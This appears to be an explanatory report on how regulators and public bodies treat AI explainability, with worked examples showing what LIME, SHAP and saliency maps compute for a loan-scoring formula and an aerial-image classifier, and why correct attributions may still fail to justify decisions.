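Explainability comes up at nearly every stage. The institution sets its own explainability requirement, which can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and the possible effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then assesses whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Whoever approves the model can accept known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them or someone justifies the exception.

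That last decision is typical for senior officials, who have to decide whether to use a model whose faults they partly know. A list of the features that mattered most in one case does little to help them. They would get more from a statement of where the model fails, how often, and what the organisation does when it fails.

A drawback of this flexibility is that two banks could set different standards for similar lending models and each defend its own. OSFI names the factors that affect how much explanation is enough, but it sets no minimum.

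### Rules that assume somebody can explain the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Canadian text was a draft, and regulators have since replaced the American ones. Only a couple of the documents explicitly mentioned explainability, but most of the duties were hard to carry out without it. A developer has to document the model's logic, a validator has to judge whether it is sound, and a board can't challenge a model that nobody can describe to it. Under the 2011 American guidance, business staff who used a model were also expected to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

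These duties are hardest to meet with a black-box model, whose steps nobody can follow. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same input. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, which makes it unclear when a model has changed enough that the bank must validate it again. OSFI leaves institutions to set their own criteria for this.

Under the rules, complexity is one factor that raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter checks. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the greatest demand for explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, but it seems reasonable for a supervisor to check most closely the models that a bank understands least.

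They also cite a Dutch example about the models that banks use to calculate their capital. European rules require these models' results to be "plausible and intuitive", but the Dutch central bank and markets authority pointed out that an AI model can produce counterintuitive results and still estimate credit exposure better than a traditional model. A supervisor who insists on intuitive results might therefore get a worse model.

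Officials don't agree on what explainability means, which makes this harder for them to sort out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected several official definitions, which differ most in who has to do the understanding.

| Source | What the definition requires | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| United States regulators, 2021 | An account of how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Not specified |
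| OCC handbook, 2021 (since withdrawn) | A reasonable understanding of the system's processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | An understanding of the model's workings in non-technical terms | Not specified, but evidently non-specialists |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Easy-to-understand information about how the system reached an outcome | The people whom the outcome affects |

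A bank whose data scientists thoroughly understood its lending model could have met the OCC's definition but failed the OECD's. Even the basic terms vary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did, and they note that NIST, the United States standards institute, uses the two words the other way round. They add that when a supervisor judges whether a model is explainable, the answer may often have to be "yes, to a certain extent", depending on the context.

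FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, assessed explainability in more depth where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It examined what drove the application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

The same uncertainty appears outside finance. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed official communications, reports, regulations and technical standards from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom from 2018 onwards, and found that they often relied on coarse notions of explanation. The paper suggests that this was because governments saw explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because nobody had agreed on what makes an explanation valid or whether organisations could feasibly provide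 one to everyone who needed it. Such vagueness leaves the organisation giving the explanation with a lot of discretion. Nannini and colleagues warn that this makes room for "ethics-washing", in which an organisation appears to meet an ethical standard without changing much. Their review predates the final AI Act and the European court's judgment on credit scoring, both of which are more specific about what an individual can demand.

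Banks and their supervisors may also disagree about how much of a system an explanation should cover. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands about consumer credit, credit risk and the detection of money laundering. They found that the two groups differed on this point, and argued for separate requirements for explaining a model and explaining the wider system around it. Five organisations in one country are a small sample, but the distinction is useful. At the loan office, the wider system would include the threshold, the caseworker's power to override the score and the procedure for complaints.

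### What lawmakers did in five cases

Large banks can employ validators, but many public bodies that have to oversee algorithms have hardly any technical staff. O'Shaughnessy studied what lawmakers do in that situation. His five cases are the American rules on credit refusals, SR 11-7, a Colorado law on insurance, a proposed European directive on liability, and an Idaho law on risk scores for people awaiting trial. He built them from policy records, earlier research and interviews.

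The Colorado law, passed in 2021, targets insurers whose use of outside consumer data and predictive models results in unfair discrimination. Insurers have to explain to the state's Division of Insurance how they use such data, but only by describing its purpose and use in general terms. The division oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff, and O'Shaughnessy thought it probably lacked the resources to judge from technical explanations whether a particular practice was discriminatory. When he was writing, the division was discussing testing results instead, by estimating customers' race from their names and addresses and looking for disparities between groups. Such a test is approximate, but it addresses fairness directly without requiring anyone to explain individual outputs.

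The European proposal covered lawsuits over harm from AI systems. It would have let courts order the disclosure of documentation and logs and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant disproved it. O'Shaughnessy reasoned that an explanation of a black-box model seldom proves causation conclusively, so lowering the burden of proof would have given such imperfect evidence more weight. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

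Idaho's 2019 law is the plainest of the five. It covers pretrial risk scores, which judges use to help decide whether to hold an accused person in jail until trial. The original bill would have banned tools that were not free from bias. A computer science professor told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would assess the tools and who would pay. Some people at the hearings could not see how one county's questionnaire, with eight equally weighted questions and no mention of race, could be racially biased. The Dutch points table shows how a simple scoring tool can be biased without mentioning race.

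The legislators dropped the prohibition and kept the transparency requirements, and the bill then passed almost unanimously. Developers must open all the documents, data and records behind a tool to public inspection, and can't use trade secrecy to withhold them. Legislators who disagreed about whether there was a problem could still agree to allow public inspection. But someone has to inspect the records, and O'Shaughnessy found that a national campaign group had used the law to obtain records, while the Idaho groups he consulted had not kept up any active work devoted to these tools.

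O'Shaughnessy concludes that explanation techniques are often too complex for overworked regulators to evaluate, too uncertain to support a pass-or-fail test that would stand up to challenge, and too restricted for policy use because they cover only a small piece of a larger system. Five hand-picked cases can't establish how common these problems are, and he agrees that the techniques remain useful to developers.

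The three problems also differ in how fixable they are. Regulators could hire more specialists, and researchers may develop more reliable methods. But even a perfectly reliable account of a model would leave out the rest of the system.

### When the supplier has the evidence

The organisation that uses a model often can't examine it. Suppose the city office buys its scoring model from a software company. The applicant asks the office why it refused her, and the supervisor asks the office whether the model is fair. The office owes the explanation, but it can't write one from the contract, user manual and score it has. The company has the code, training data and test results, and may regard all of them as trade secrets.

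This is common even among financial firms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because they relied on other companies' models. Developers of language models often disclose little about their training data, so a supplier that builds a product on another company's model may not know what that model was trained on either.

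Supervisors have given quite different answers to the problem:

- Japan's guidance concedes that a firm may have to validate a bought-in model on the best information available.
- The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs and observes what happens to the outputs, and on comparison with other models. Under the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never receive the code, data or method, but still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance.
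- Under the rules of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must treat a bought-in model that it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

Canadian financial institutions asked their supervisor, OSFI, for some relief from the requirements of *Guideline E-23*. In the letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI answered questions about suppliers who refuse to share documentation, black-box products, and models that contain another company's model. It made no exception for any of them. The institution is responsible for obtaining adequate documentation and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OSFI also refused a general grace period for validating suppliers' updates after they go live, though an institution may adopt a policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

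Testing from outside can answer some of a supervisor's questions. If the contract allowed it, the city office could run past applications through the bought-in model without seeing the code, then compare the scores with actual repayments or count how many newcomers the model rejects. It would be much harder to find out whether the supplier had trained the model on people like the city's applicants, or why it had chosen a particular feature.

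Legislators tend to describe these issues as a problem of responsibility. The United Kingdom parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee objects that AI systems are opaque, making it unclear why they produce their results, and that people often do not know a system is affecting them. It is concerned that this leads to discrimination, invasions of privacy, and harm without an effective remedy. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Explaining one prisoner's score might help him challenge it, but the committee's complaint about profiling concerns a pattern across many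 prisoners.

The committee also concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify the risks. It wants the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government has not adopted these recommendations as law.

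OSFI leaves the burden with the buyer, while the committee would shift more of it to the developer. OSFI's approach may work for a large bank, which can switch suppliers if one refuses to share its files. A city office with a small budget and two possible suppliers has much less bargaining power, and if both refuse, it must either use a model it can't explain or go without one.

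## What do feature attributions and saliency maps compute?

The city office can't see inside the scoring model it bought, but it can enter an application, note the score, change one detail and run the model again. The feature attribution methods LIME and SHAP need only this kind of access, which helps to explain their popularity. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* draws on 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods. LIME and SHAP are among the roughly 9% of methods that at least ten of the surveys mention. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, financial firms used feature importance scores and SHAP more than any other method.

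The loan formula is a good test for both methods, because anyone can check the results by hand:

score = 20 + 10 × income − 6 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

The refused applicant has an income of 2 (in thousands of euros a month), three missed payments and four years at her address, so she scores 34.

### LIME and the slopes around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused applicant, LIME works like this:

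1. It invents several thousand applicants by varying her details.
2. It runs each of them through the model and records the score.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble her.
4. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and tries hardest to get the heavily weighted applicants right.
5. It reports the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

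In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained, z is an invented applicant, and Σ sums over all the invented applicants. The squared bracket is g's error on z. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and the real applicant and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, for instance by ruling out any g with more than a few features.

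The closeness weights apply to the invented applicants, not to the features. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote for supervisors, where they describe LIME as giving higher weights to the risk factors that leave the output most similar.

Suppose LIME generates a person who earns €2,300 a month but otherwise matches the applicant. The formula gives this person 37 points. It gives 40 to someone who differs from the applicant only in having one fewer missed payment, and 37 to someone who differs only in having one more year at the address. The only weighted sum that fits all the generated people has slopes of 10 for income, −6 for missed payments and 3 for years at the address, so LIME has recovered the formula. With a black-box model, the slopes would hold only for people similar to the applicant and could be different for the next one.

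An official with these numbers may say, "For applicants similar to her, an extra €1,000 a month goes with about 10 more points, an extra missed payment with 6 fewer, and an extra year at the address with 3 more."

That calculation keeps each feature in its original units. By default, LIME's standard software for tables of data instead sorts each feature's values into four bins that hold equal numbers of people, and records only whether an invented applicant falls in the same bin as the real one. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, for a linear model such as the loan formula, LIME's weights are proportional to the slopes but not equal to them. They also proved that features the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

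Suppose the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes earn €1,800 a month on average, and everyone else averages €3,400. The refused applicant is in the lowest quarter, so the software would report roughly 10 × (1.8 − 3.4) = −16 for her income. This compares people in her income bin with people in the other bins. Everyone in the same bins as her would get the same explanation, whatever their exact incomes. An official therefore needs to know which version of LIME produced a result before repeating it, since income can come out as +10 in one version and −16 in the other.

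### SHAP and the distance from an average applicant

SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its output for the baseline, and divides it among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took the arithmetic from the Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Let the baseline be the average applicant of the previous year, who earned €3,000 a month, had missed one payment and had lived at the same address for five years. This average applicant scores 20 + 30 − 6 + 15 = 59. We can get from there to the refused applicant by switching one feature at a time to her values:

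| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 3 | 1 | 5 | 59 | |
| Switch income | 2 | 1 | 5 | 49 | −10 |
| Switch missed payments | 2 | 3 | 5 | 37 | −12 |
| Switch years at address | 2 | 3 | 4 | 34 | −3 |

In many models the size of each change depends on the order of switching. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features. The attribution φᵢ of a feature i is

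φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features. S is a set of features, not including i, that have already switched to her values, and |S| is its size. f(S) is the model's expected output for someone who has her values on the features in S and otherwise resembles the baseline. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The sum runs over every possible S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. Each of the other two features is the only one before i in a sixth of the orders.

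The loan formula adds its parts together, so switching her income lowers her score by 10 points whatever order the features are switched in. For such formulas, if the calculation treats the features as independent, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut of multiplying a feature's slope by the person's distance from that feature's average.

- Income: 10 × (2 − 3) = −10
- Missed payments: −6 × (3 − 1) = −12
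- Years at address: 3 × (4 − 5) = −3

These add up to −25, which is exactly 34 − 59. (The paper gives the formula's constant, here 20, as the starting point for the shortcut. That must be a slip, since 20 − 25 is −5 and not her score.)

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution method that adds up contributions in this way has three properties they considered desirable. The contributions must sum to the model's actual output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that several popular importance measures for models built from decision trees lack the last property. The proof determines how to divide the 25 points but not who belongs in the baseline, and a different baseline would give different numbers.

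The number of sets S doubles with each added feature. Three features give eight sets and a hundred give more than 10³⁰, so software has to approximate or use a shortcut. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact shortcut for tree models, which let them explain one output of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

Based on this output, an official may say, "The model gave her 25 points fewer than last year's average applicant: 12 for her missed payments, 10 for her income and 3 for her time at the address."

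Organisations often turn these numbers into percentages. One company in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which helps financial institutions explain credit models, produced sentences like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite similar wording from guidance for insurance supervisors, in which a customer learns that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. For the loan applicant, the figures would be 48% for missed payments, 40% for income and 12% for years at the address. These are percentages of the gap between her score and the average applicant's, not of the decision, which also depended on a threshold of 50 that the calculation leaves out.

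### Plus ten and minus ten

Put side by side, the results of the two methods seem to contradict each other.

| Feature | Her value | Average | Slope near her (LIME, original units) | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000 a month) | 2 | 3 | +10 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −6 | −12 |
| Years at address | 4 | 5 | +3 | −3 |

Both numbers are correct. The slope shows that her score would rise by 10 points for each additional thousand euros of income. The SHAP value shows that her present income lowered her score by 10 points compared with an average income. An official who saw only the −10 might wrongly tell her that the model counts income against people. If the official saw only the +10, he might tell her that her income had helped her, when it had lowered her score compared with the average applicant's income.

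The rankings differ as well. Income has the steepest slope, but missed payments have the largest SHAP value, because she has two more missed payments than average, while her income is only €1,000 below average. The slopes also depend on the units. If the office recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the slope for income would shrink from 10 to 0.01 and income would drop from first place to last, while its SHAP value would stay at −10. A notice that lists "the most important factors" could therefore start with either income or missed payments, depending on the method.

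### A rule with an "and" in it

The loan formula is an unusually easy case for these methods because its features never interact. Suppose the office adds a rule that an applicant loses another 20 points if she has three or more missed payments *and* has lived at her address for less than five years. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so her score drops from 34 to 14.

Take as the baseline a single applicant with last year's average values, who meets neither condition. Switching only the missed payments doesn't trigger the new rule, and neither does switching only the address. Whichever of the two comes later triggers it and takes the whole loss of 20. Each comes later in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each of them −10 on top of what it had before:

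- Income: −10
- Missed payments: −12 − 10 = −22
- Years at address: −3 − 10 = −13

The total is again correct (14 − 59 = −45), but the three numbers don't show that the rule applies only when both conditions hold. If the office had instead made two separate rules, one deducting 10 points for three or more missed payments and the other deducting 10 points for less than five years at the address, SHAP would produce the same three numbers. Yet another year at her address would gain the applicant 23 points under the joint rule and only 13 under the separate ones. LIME's usual weighted sum doesn't show this difference either, because it has no term for two conditions that hold together.

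Lundberg and colleagues use a similar example, in which a patient's risk score is 20 on average but 80 for someone with both a fever and a cough. SHAP gives each symptom 30 of the 60 extra points. They asked 34 people, who were not selected for technical expertise, to divide the 60 points, and an equal split was the most popular answer. The equal split may well be fair, but a doctor who sees "fever 30, cough 30" can't tell that the model raises the score only when both symptoms are present.

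The same thing happens when a model multiplies features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model that computes X₁ + 2 × X₂ × X₃, where the three features are independent and each averages zero. When all three equal 1, the output is 3 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1. Yet changing X₂ or X₃ would affect the output twice as much as changing X₁. The paper proposes giving X₂ and X₃ a single attribution as a pair.

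Lundberg and colleagues proposed a different remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate what two features do jointly from what each does alone. Applied to the loan case with the new rule, they give:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Income alone | −10 |
| Missed payments alone | −12 |
| Years at address alone | −3 |
| Missed payments and years at address together | −20 |

This describes the rule much better, and an office that uses SHAP on a model with interactions should probably ask for it. The description still leaves out the cut-offs of three payments and five years. The list also grows quickly, since 20 features make 190 pairs, and a rule with three conditions needs triples too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension that covers interactions among any number of features. If it includes interactions of every size, the breakdown is exact, but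 for 20 features it can have more than a million terms, too many for anyone to read.

### Maps of an image

Public bodies also use models on images. Suppose a tax office has a neural network that searches aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. The features are now the pixels. A list of several hundred thousand attributions would be useless, so the software shows them as colours on the photograph.

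The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The network computes a score S(I) for the label "pool" from an image I. Near one particular photograph, I₀, a weighted sum approximates that score:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient. It contains one slope for each input number, and each slope measures how much the score would change if that number changed slightly while the others stayed the same. The constant b makes the approximation equal the score at I₀. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of their slopes, ignoring plus and minus signs.

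Gradient saliency gives slopes, as LIME does in original units, but calculates them from inside the network instead of by trial runs. Applied to the loan formula, it would give 10, 6 and 3, without the minus sign on missed payments, so the map would show that missed payments matter but not in which direction. From the map of the photograph, the tax official can conclude that a slight change to the bright pixels would move the "pool" score more than an equally slight change elsewhere.

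Simonyan and colleagues wanted to see what image networks had learned and to locate objects without training on marked locations. They used a method based on saliency maps to enter a 2013 object-locating contest, where its error rate was 46.4%. The winner, whose method could train on marked locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The maps were quite good at finding objects, but this is a different task from justifying a decision.

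Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled, and a photograph with a cat and a dog in it can produce nearly the same map for either label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method to show which region belongs to which label. It uses one of the last layers of the network, which consists of many small grids. Each grid, called a feature map, records where in the picture the network has detected some pattern it learned in training. Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters for the label, and then adds the grids together:

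αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU( Σ αₖ × Aₖ )

Here y is the network's score for the label, Aₖ is the k-th grid, Aₖ(i, j) is its value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in a grid. So αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to the values in the k-th grid. In the second line, Σ adds up all the grids, each multiplied by its αₖ, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.

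For two networks that were standard at the time, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the photograph, so its soft edges aren't precise outlines. Because ReLU removes the negative values, the map shows only what raised the score. If a blue tarpaulin on one side of the garden lowered the "pool" score, that part of the map stays blank, as it would if the tarpaulin had no influence. The official could say that the map shows roughly the areas of the photograph that raised the network's score for "pool".

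Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which of two objects in a picture a saliency map was made for. Online workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with an older gradient method.

### What developers find with them

Attributions have been most useful to the people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help someone decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it. One of their main worries was data leakage, where the training data contain a clue that won't be available in real use. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID number will do very well in tests, but its developers can spot the problem immediately if an attribution ranks "patient ID" first.

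In an example from the LIME paper, a model sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version without many of those clues scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers who were not experts in machine learning then used LIME's output to remove irrelevant words. Three workers in turn cleaned up each model, taking about 11 minutes in total, and the resulting models did much better on the web pages.

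Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 suspected it was relying on the snow. After they saw explanations of the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a fault with more obvious consequences for public policy. They used pictures from an image search to train a network to tell doctors from nurses. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

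SHAP has revealed the same kind of error more recently. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems, reports that in an early version of its test, 99.7% of the total importance fell on the columns that defined the right answer and on copies of them. The model had learned the labelling rule instead of anything about water, and its accuracy score did not reveal this.

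Companies use the methods in much the same way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. At financial institutions, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a credit model went live, to check that it used the features a human would use. A company that analysed videos of drivers had a model for detecting raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the model relied mainly on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The maps helped with individual videos, but the company found no useful way to combine them across a hundred million frames. A supervisor who wanted to know how the system behaved in general would have the same difficulty.

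In each of these successes, the developer already knows roughly what the model should be using, so a single feature that doesn't belong is enough to start an investigation. It hardly matters whether that feature's share is 40% or 60%. She can then remove it, retrain the model and see whether the model improves. A caseworker with one applicant's attribution can't do any of this. Even data scientists often over-trusted and misused these tools, according to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems.

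The non-profit Partnership on AI, which published the interview study on deployment, concluded that the methods needed to improve before they could help policymakers and the public evaluate automated decisions. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a limit that better methods would not remove. A feature gets its weight because it helped the model predict accurately during training. Anyone who wants to know whether it *should* have that weight has to ask the people who chose the data and decided what the model was for.

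## Why can a correct attribution still fail to answer the question asked?

Suppose the city office has a SHAP explanation of its refusal that describes exactly what the model did, and the office has read it correctly. The applicant scored 25 points below last year's average applicant, with 12 of those points attributed to missed payments, 10 to income and 3 to time at her address. Real attributions are often less reliable, but even a perfect one would not answer most of the questions people bring to the office.

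*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart et al., 2019) calls explanations such as attributions "inside" explanations, because they help people in the field debug and validate models. Policymakers, officials and the public need "outside" explanations, which must be true to the model, make sense to people without technical training, and answer "why" questions.

| Question | What the attribution shows | What is missing |
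|---|---|---|
| Applicant: Which of my details lowered my score? | Missed payments, income and time at her address, compared with the average applicant | Very little, if she can also check the recorded values |
| Applicant: Why did you refuse me, and what would have been enough? | A gap of 25 points to the average applicant | The threshold of 50 and her shortfall of 16 |
| Caseworker: What help would make her more likely to repay? | Missed payments lowered her score the most | Why she missed them |
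| Director: Do our rules allow this refusal? | Which features the model used | The rule, and an argument that connects it to her case |
| Tax official: Has this household built a pool? | Which pixels raised the network's score | What the network took them for |
| Supervisor: How often is the model wrong, and about whom? | Nothing beyond this applicant | Repayment records, and data on groups of applicants |

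### Twenty-five points below average, sixteen below the line

The applicant scored 34, which was 16 points short of the 50 she needed for a loan. Her attributions add up to −25 because they measure her distance from the average applicant, who scored 59. If the office had set the threshold at 30, it would have approved her, and her attributions would have been the same. Someone who scored 55 would get a loan even though their attributions would add up to −4.

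This can mislead her about what would have helped. With no missed payments, she would have scored 52 and passed. But the attribution gives missed payments only 12 points, less than the 16 she needed, so she may conclude that a clean record would not have been enough. The 12 points cover only the difference between her three missed payments and the average applicant's one.

The office could choose a better baseline, such as the average of the applicants who only just passed. Against that baseline, her attributions are −10 for income, −12 for missed payments and +6 for time at her address, which now counts in her favour. They add up to her actual shortfall of 16. An office that sends out attributions should probably use a baseline like this, although the −12 still understates what a clean record would have gained her.

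The lender could also apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. With last year's average applicant as the baseline, the applicant's income and missed payments then get −½ each, and her time at the address gets zero. This is because, when her values replace the average ones one at a time, whichever of income and missed payments is replaced first always takes the score below the 50 points needed for approval. An average income would have brought her to only 44 points, and an average number of missed payments to only 46, so neither change alone would have got her the loan. The attributions don't show this, even though they seem to state clearly what decided the case.

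### Asthma and the risk of dying

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a medical case in which a feature predicted an outcome without causing it. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because people with asthma monitored their breathing and came to hospital earlier, where doctors considered them high-risk and treated them sooner and more intensively.

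A faithful attribution for one of these patients would show that asthma lowered her risk score. If a hospital therefore treated her less urgently, it would withhold the urgent care that had kept patients like her alive.

Caseworkers have the same problem when they decide what kind of help to offer. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a student who, according to a model, is unlikely to finish school on time. The student may be struggling with one course, or may have trouble with bullying, transport, illness or family obligations, and each of these calls for different help. If the model relies mainly on absences, the attribution could be the same for a bullied student and a sick one. Likewise, the attribution for the loan applicant's missed payments is −12 whether she lost her job, she forgot to pay, or her bank made a mistake.

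The same researchers still think attributions can help people who know the field well by suggesting where to look. But when they reviewed existing work in 2020, they found no evidence that explaining individual predictions helped anyone choose a better intervention. They suggest that caseworkers may also need to know which interventions similar people received.

### A judge's reasons and a judge's neurons

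The office's director has to defend the refusal as lawful. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, by Łukasz Górski, argues that technical explanations are the wrong kind of explanation for this purpose. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the reasons they give others for accepting it).

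A judge may reach a view partly through intuition or bias, but the written judgment has to set out the facts and the law. Nobody expects it to report which neurons fired or where the judge's mind wandered. Górski writes that in many situations, explainable AI provides the equivalent of a report on which neurons fired.

He also compares a credit score to expert testimony. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a court can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert has decided. A bank that relies on an outside agency's score is in a similar position. Telling an applicant that the model produced a score of 34 is like telling a litigant what the expert concluded, and an attribution adds only how the model reached that score.

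Górski argues that a justification needs a convincing account of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that both the affected person and the supervising bodies can follow. The city's justification might read: "The scheme allows us to lend only to residents who are likely to repay. You missed three payments last year. Four in ten past borrowers with scores like yours did not repay, and the council accepts at most two in ten." The applicant could dispute any of these sentences, but the attribution would have supplied only part of the second one.

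The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. An attribution can show that a lender used someone's shopping habits, but not whether it needed to. Górski also cites guidance, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which organisations should explain why they consider the categories of data they use pertinent. He argues that without this kind of justification, a right to explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations formally comply but the affected person gains nothing.

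*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) reaches a similar view by asking why the law wants reasons at all. It identifies four purposes:

- to make decisions better and more just
- to support due process
- to affirm the human agency of both the decision-maker and the person concerned
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, through legitimacy, accountability and guidance

An attribution that software produces after a refusal does not serve the first purpose. An official who has to write down reasons may notice that they are weak and change the decision, but no official has to do this when software produces the explanation afterwards.

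In *An Uninterpretable Right*, Engelfriet (2025) makes the stronger claim that legal and machine reasoning are deeply mismatched. Legal explanations presuppose causes that people can understand and norms that justify the decision, and in his view most modern machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. Counterfactual explanations don't solve this, because a clearly described statistical inference is still a statistical inference. Engelfriet accepts that explanations may help auditors, but considers them insufficient as a legal foundation for accountability. He proposes a four-part test of legal adequacy, the "legitimacy bridge", that ties transparency to justification.

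This is convincing as a claim about what a model can supply, but it does not mean that nobody can justify a decision based on machine learning. The city can justify its loan rule using the scheme's purpose and its repayment records, whatever method produced the weights.

Like judges, lenders can write respectable reasons for decisions they reached on other grounds. If a lender only had to justify its refusals, it could reject people because of their neighbourhood and cite their income in the letter. The European court's demand for the procedure "actually applied" guards against this. A justification therefore needs something like a faithful attribution to check that the facts in the letter are the ones the model used.

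### Where the network looked

According to Gilpin and colleagues, saliency maps are among the methods that can explain why a particular input led to a particular output, but not why certain parts of the input mattered most or how to change the output.

Suppose the map highlights a blue rectangle in someone's garden during the tax office's search for swimming pools, and the householder says it is a trampoline. The map doesn't help to settle the dispute, because both sides already agree that a blue object is there and disagree only about what it is. The official can't tell from the map whether the network responded to water, the colour or a paved edge, and so can't tell whether it had any good basis for calling the object a pool.

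Some features also have no location in an image. Gilpin and colleagues mention a breast cancer model that had learned to recognise the scanner's resolution, which predicted cancer very accurately. Resolution is a property of the whole picture, so no highlighted area could represent it. If the map highlighted a tumour, it would probably reassure a doctor. The snow behind the wolves was a much easier fault to find because it was in one part of the picture and was easy to name.

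### What one case leaves out

A supervisor could read a thousand accurate attributions without learning how often the model is wrong, because none of them contains what happened afterwards.

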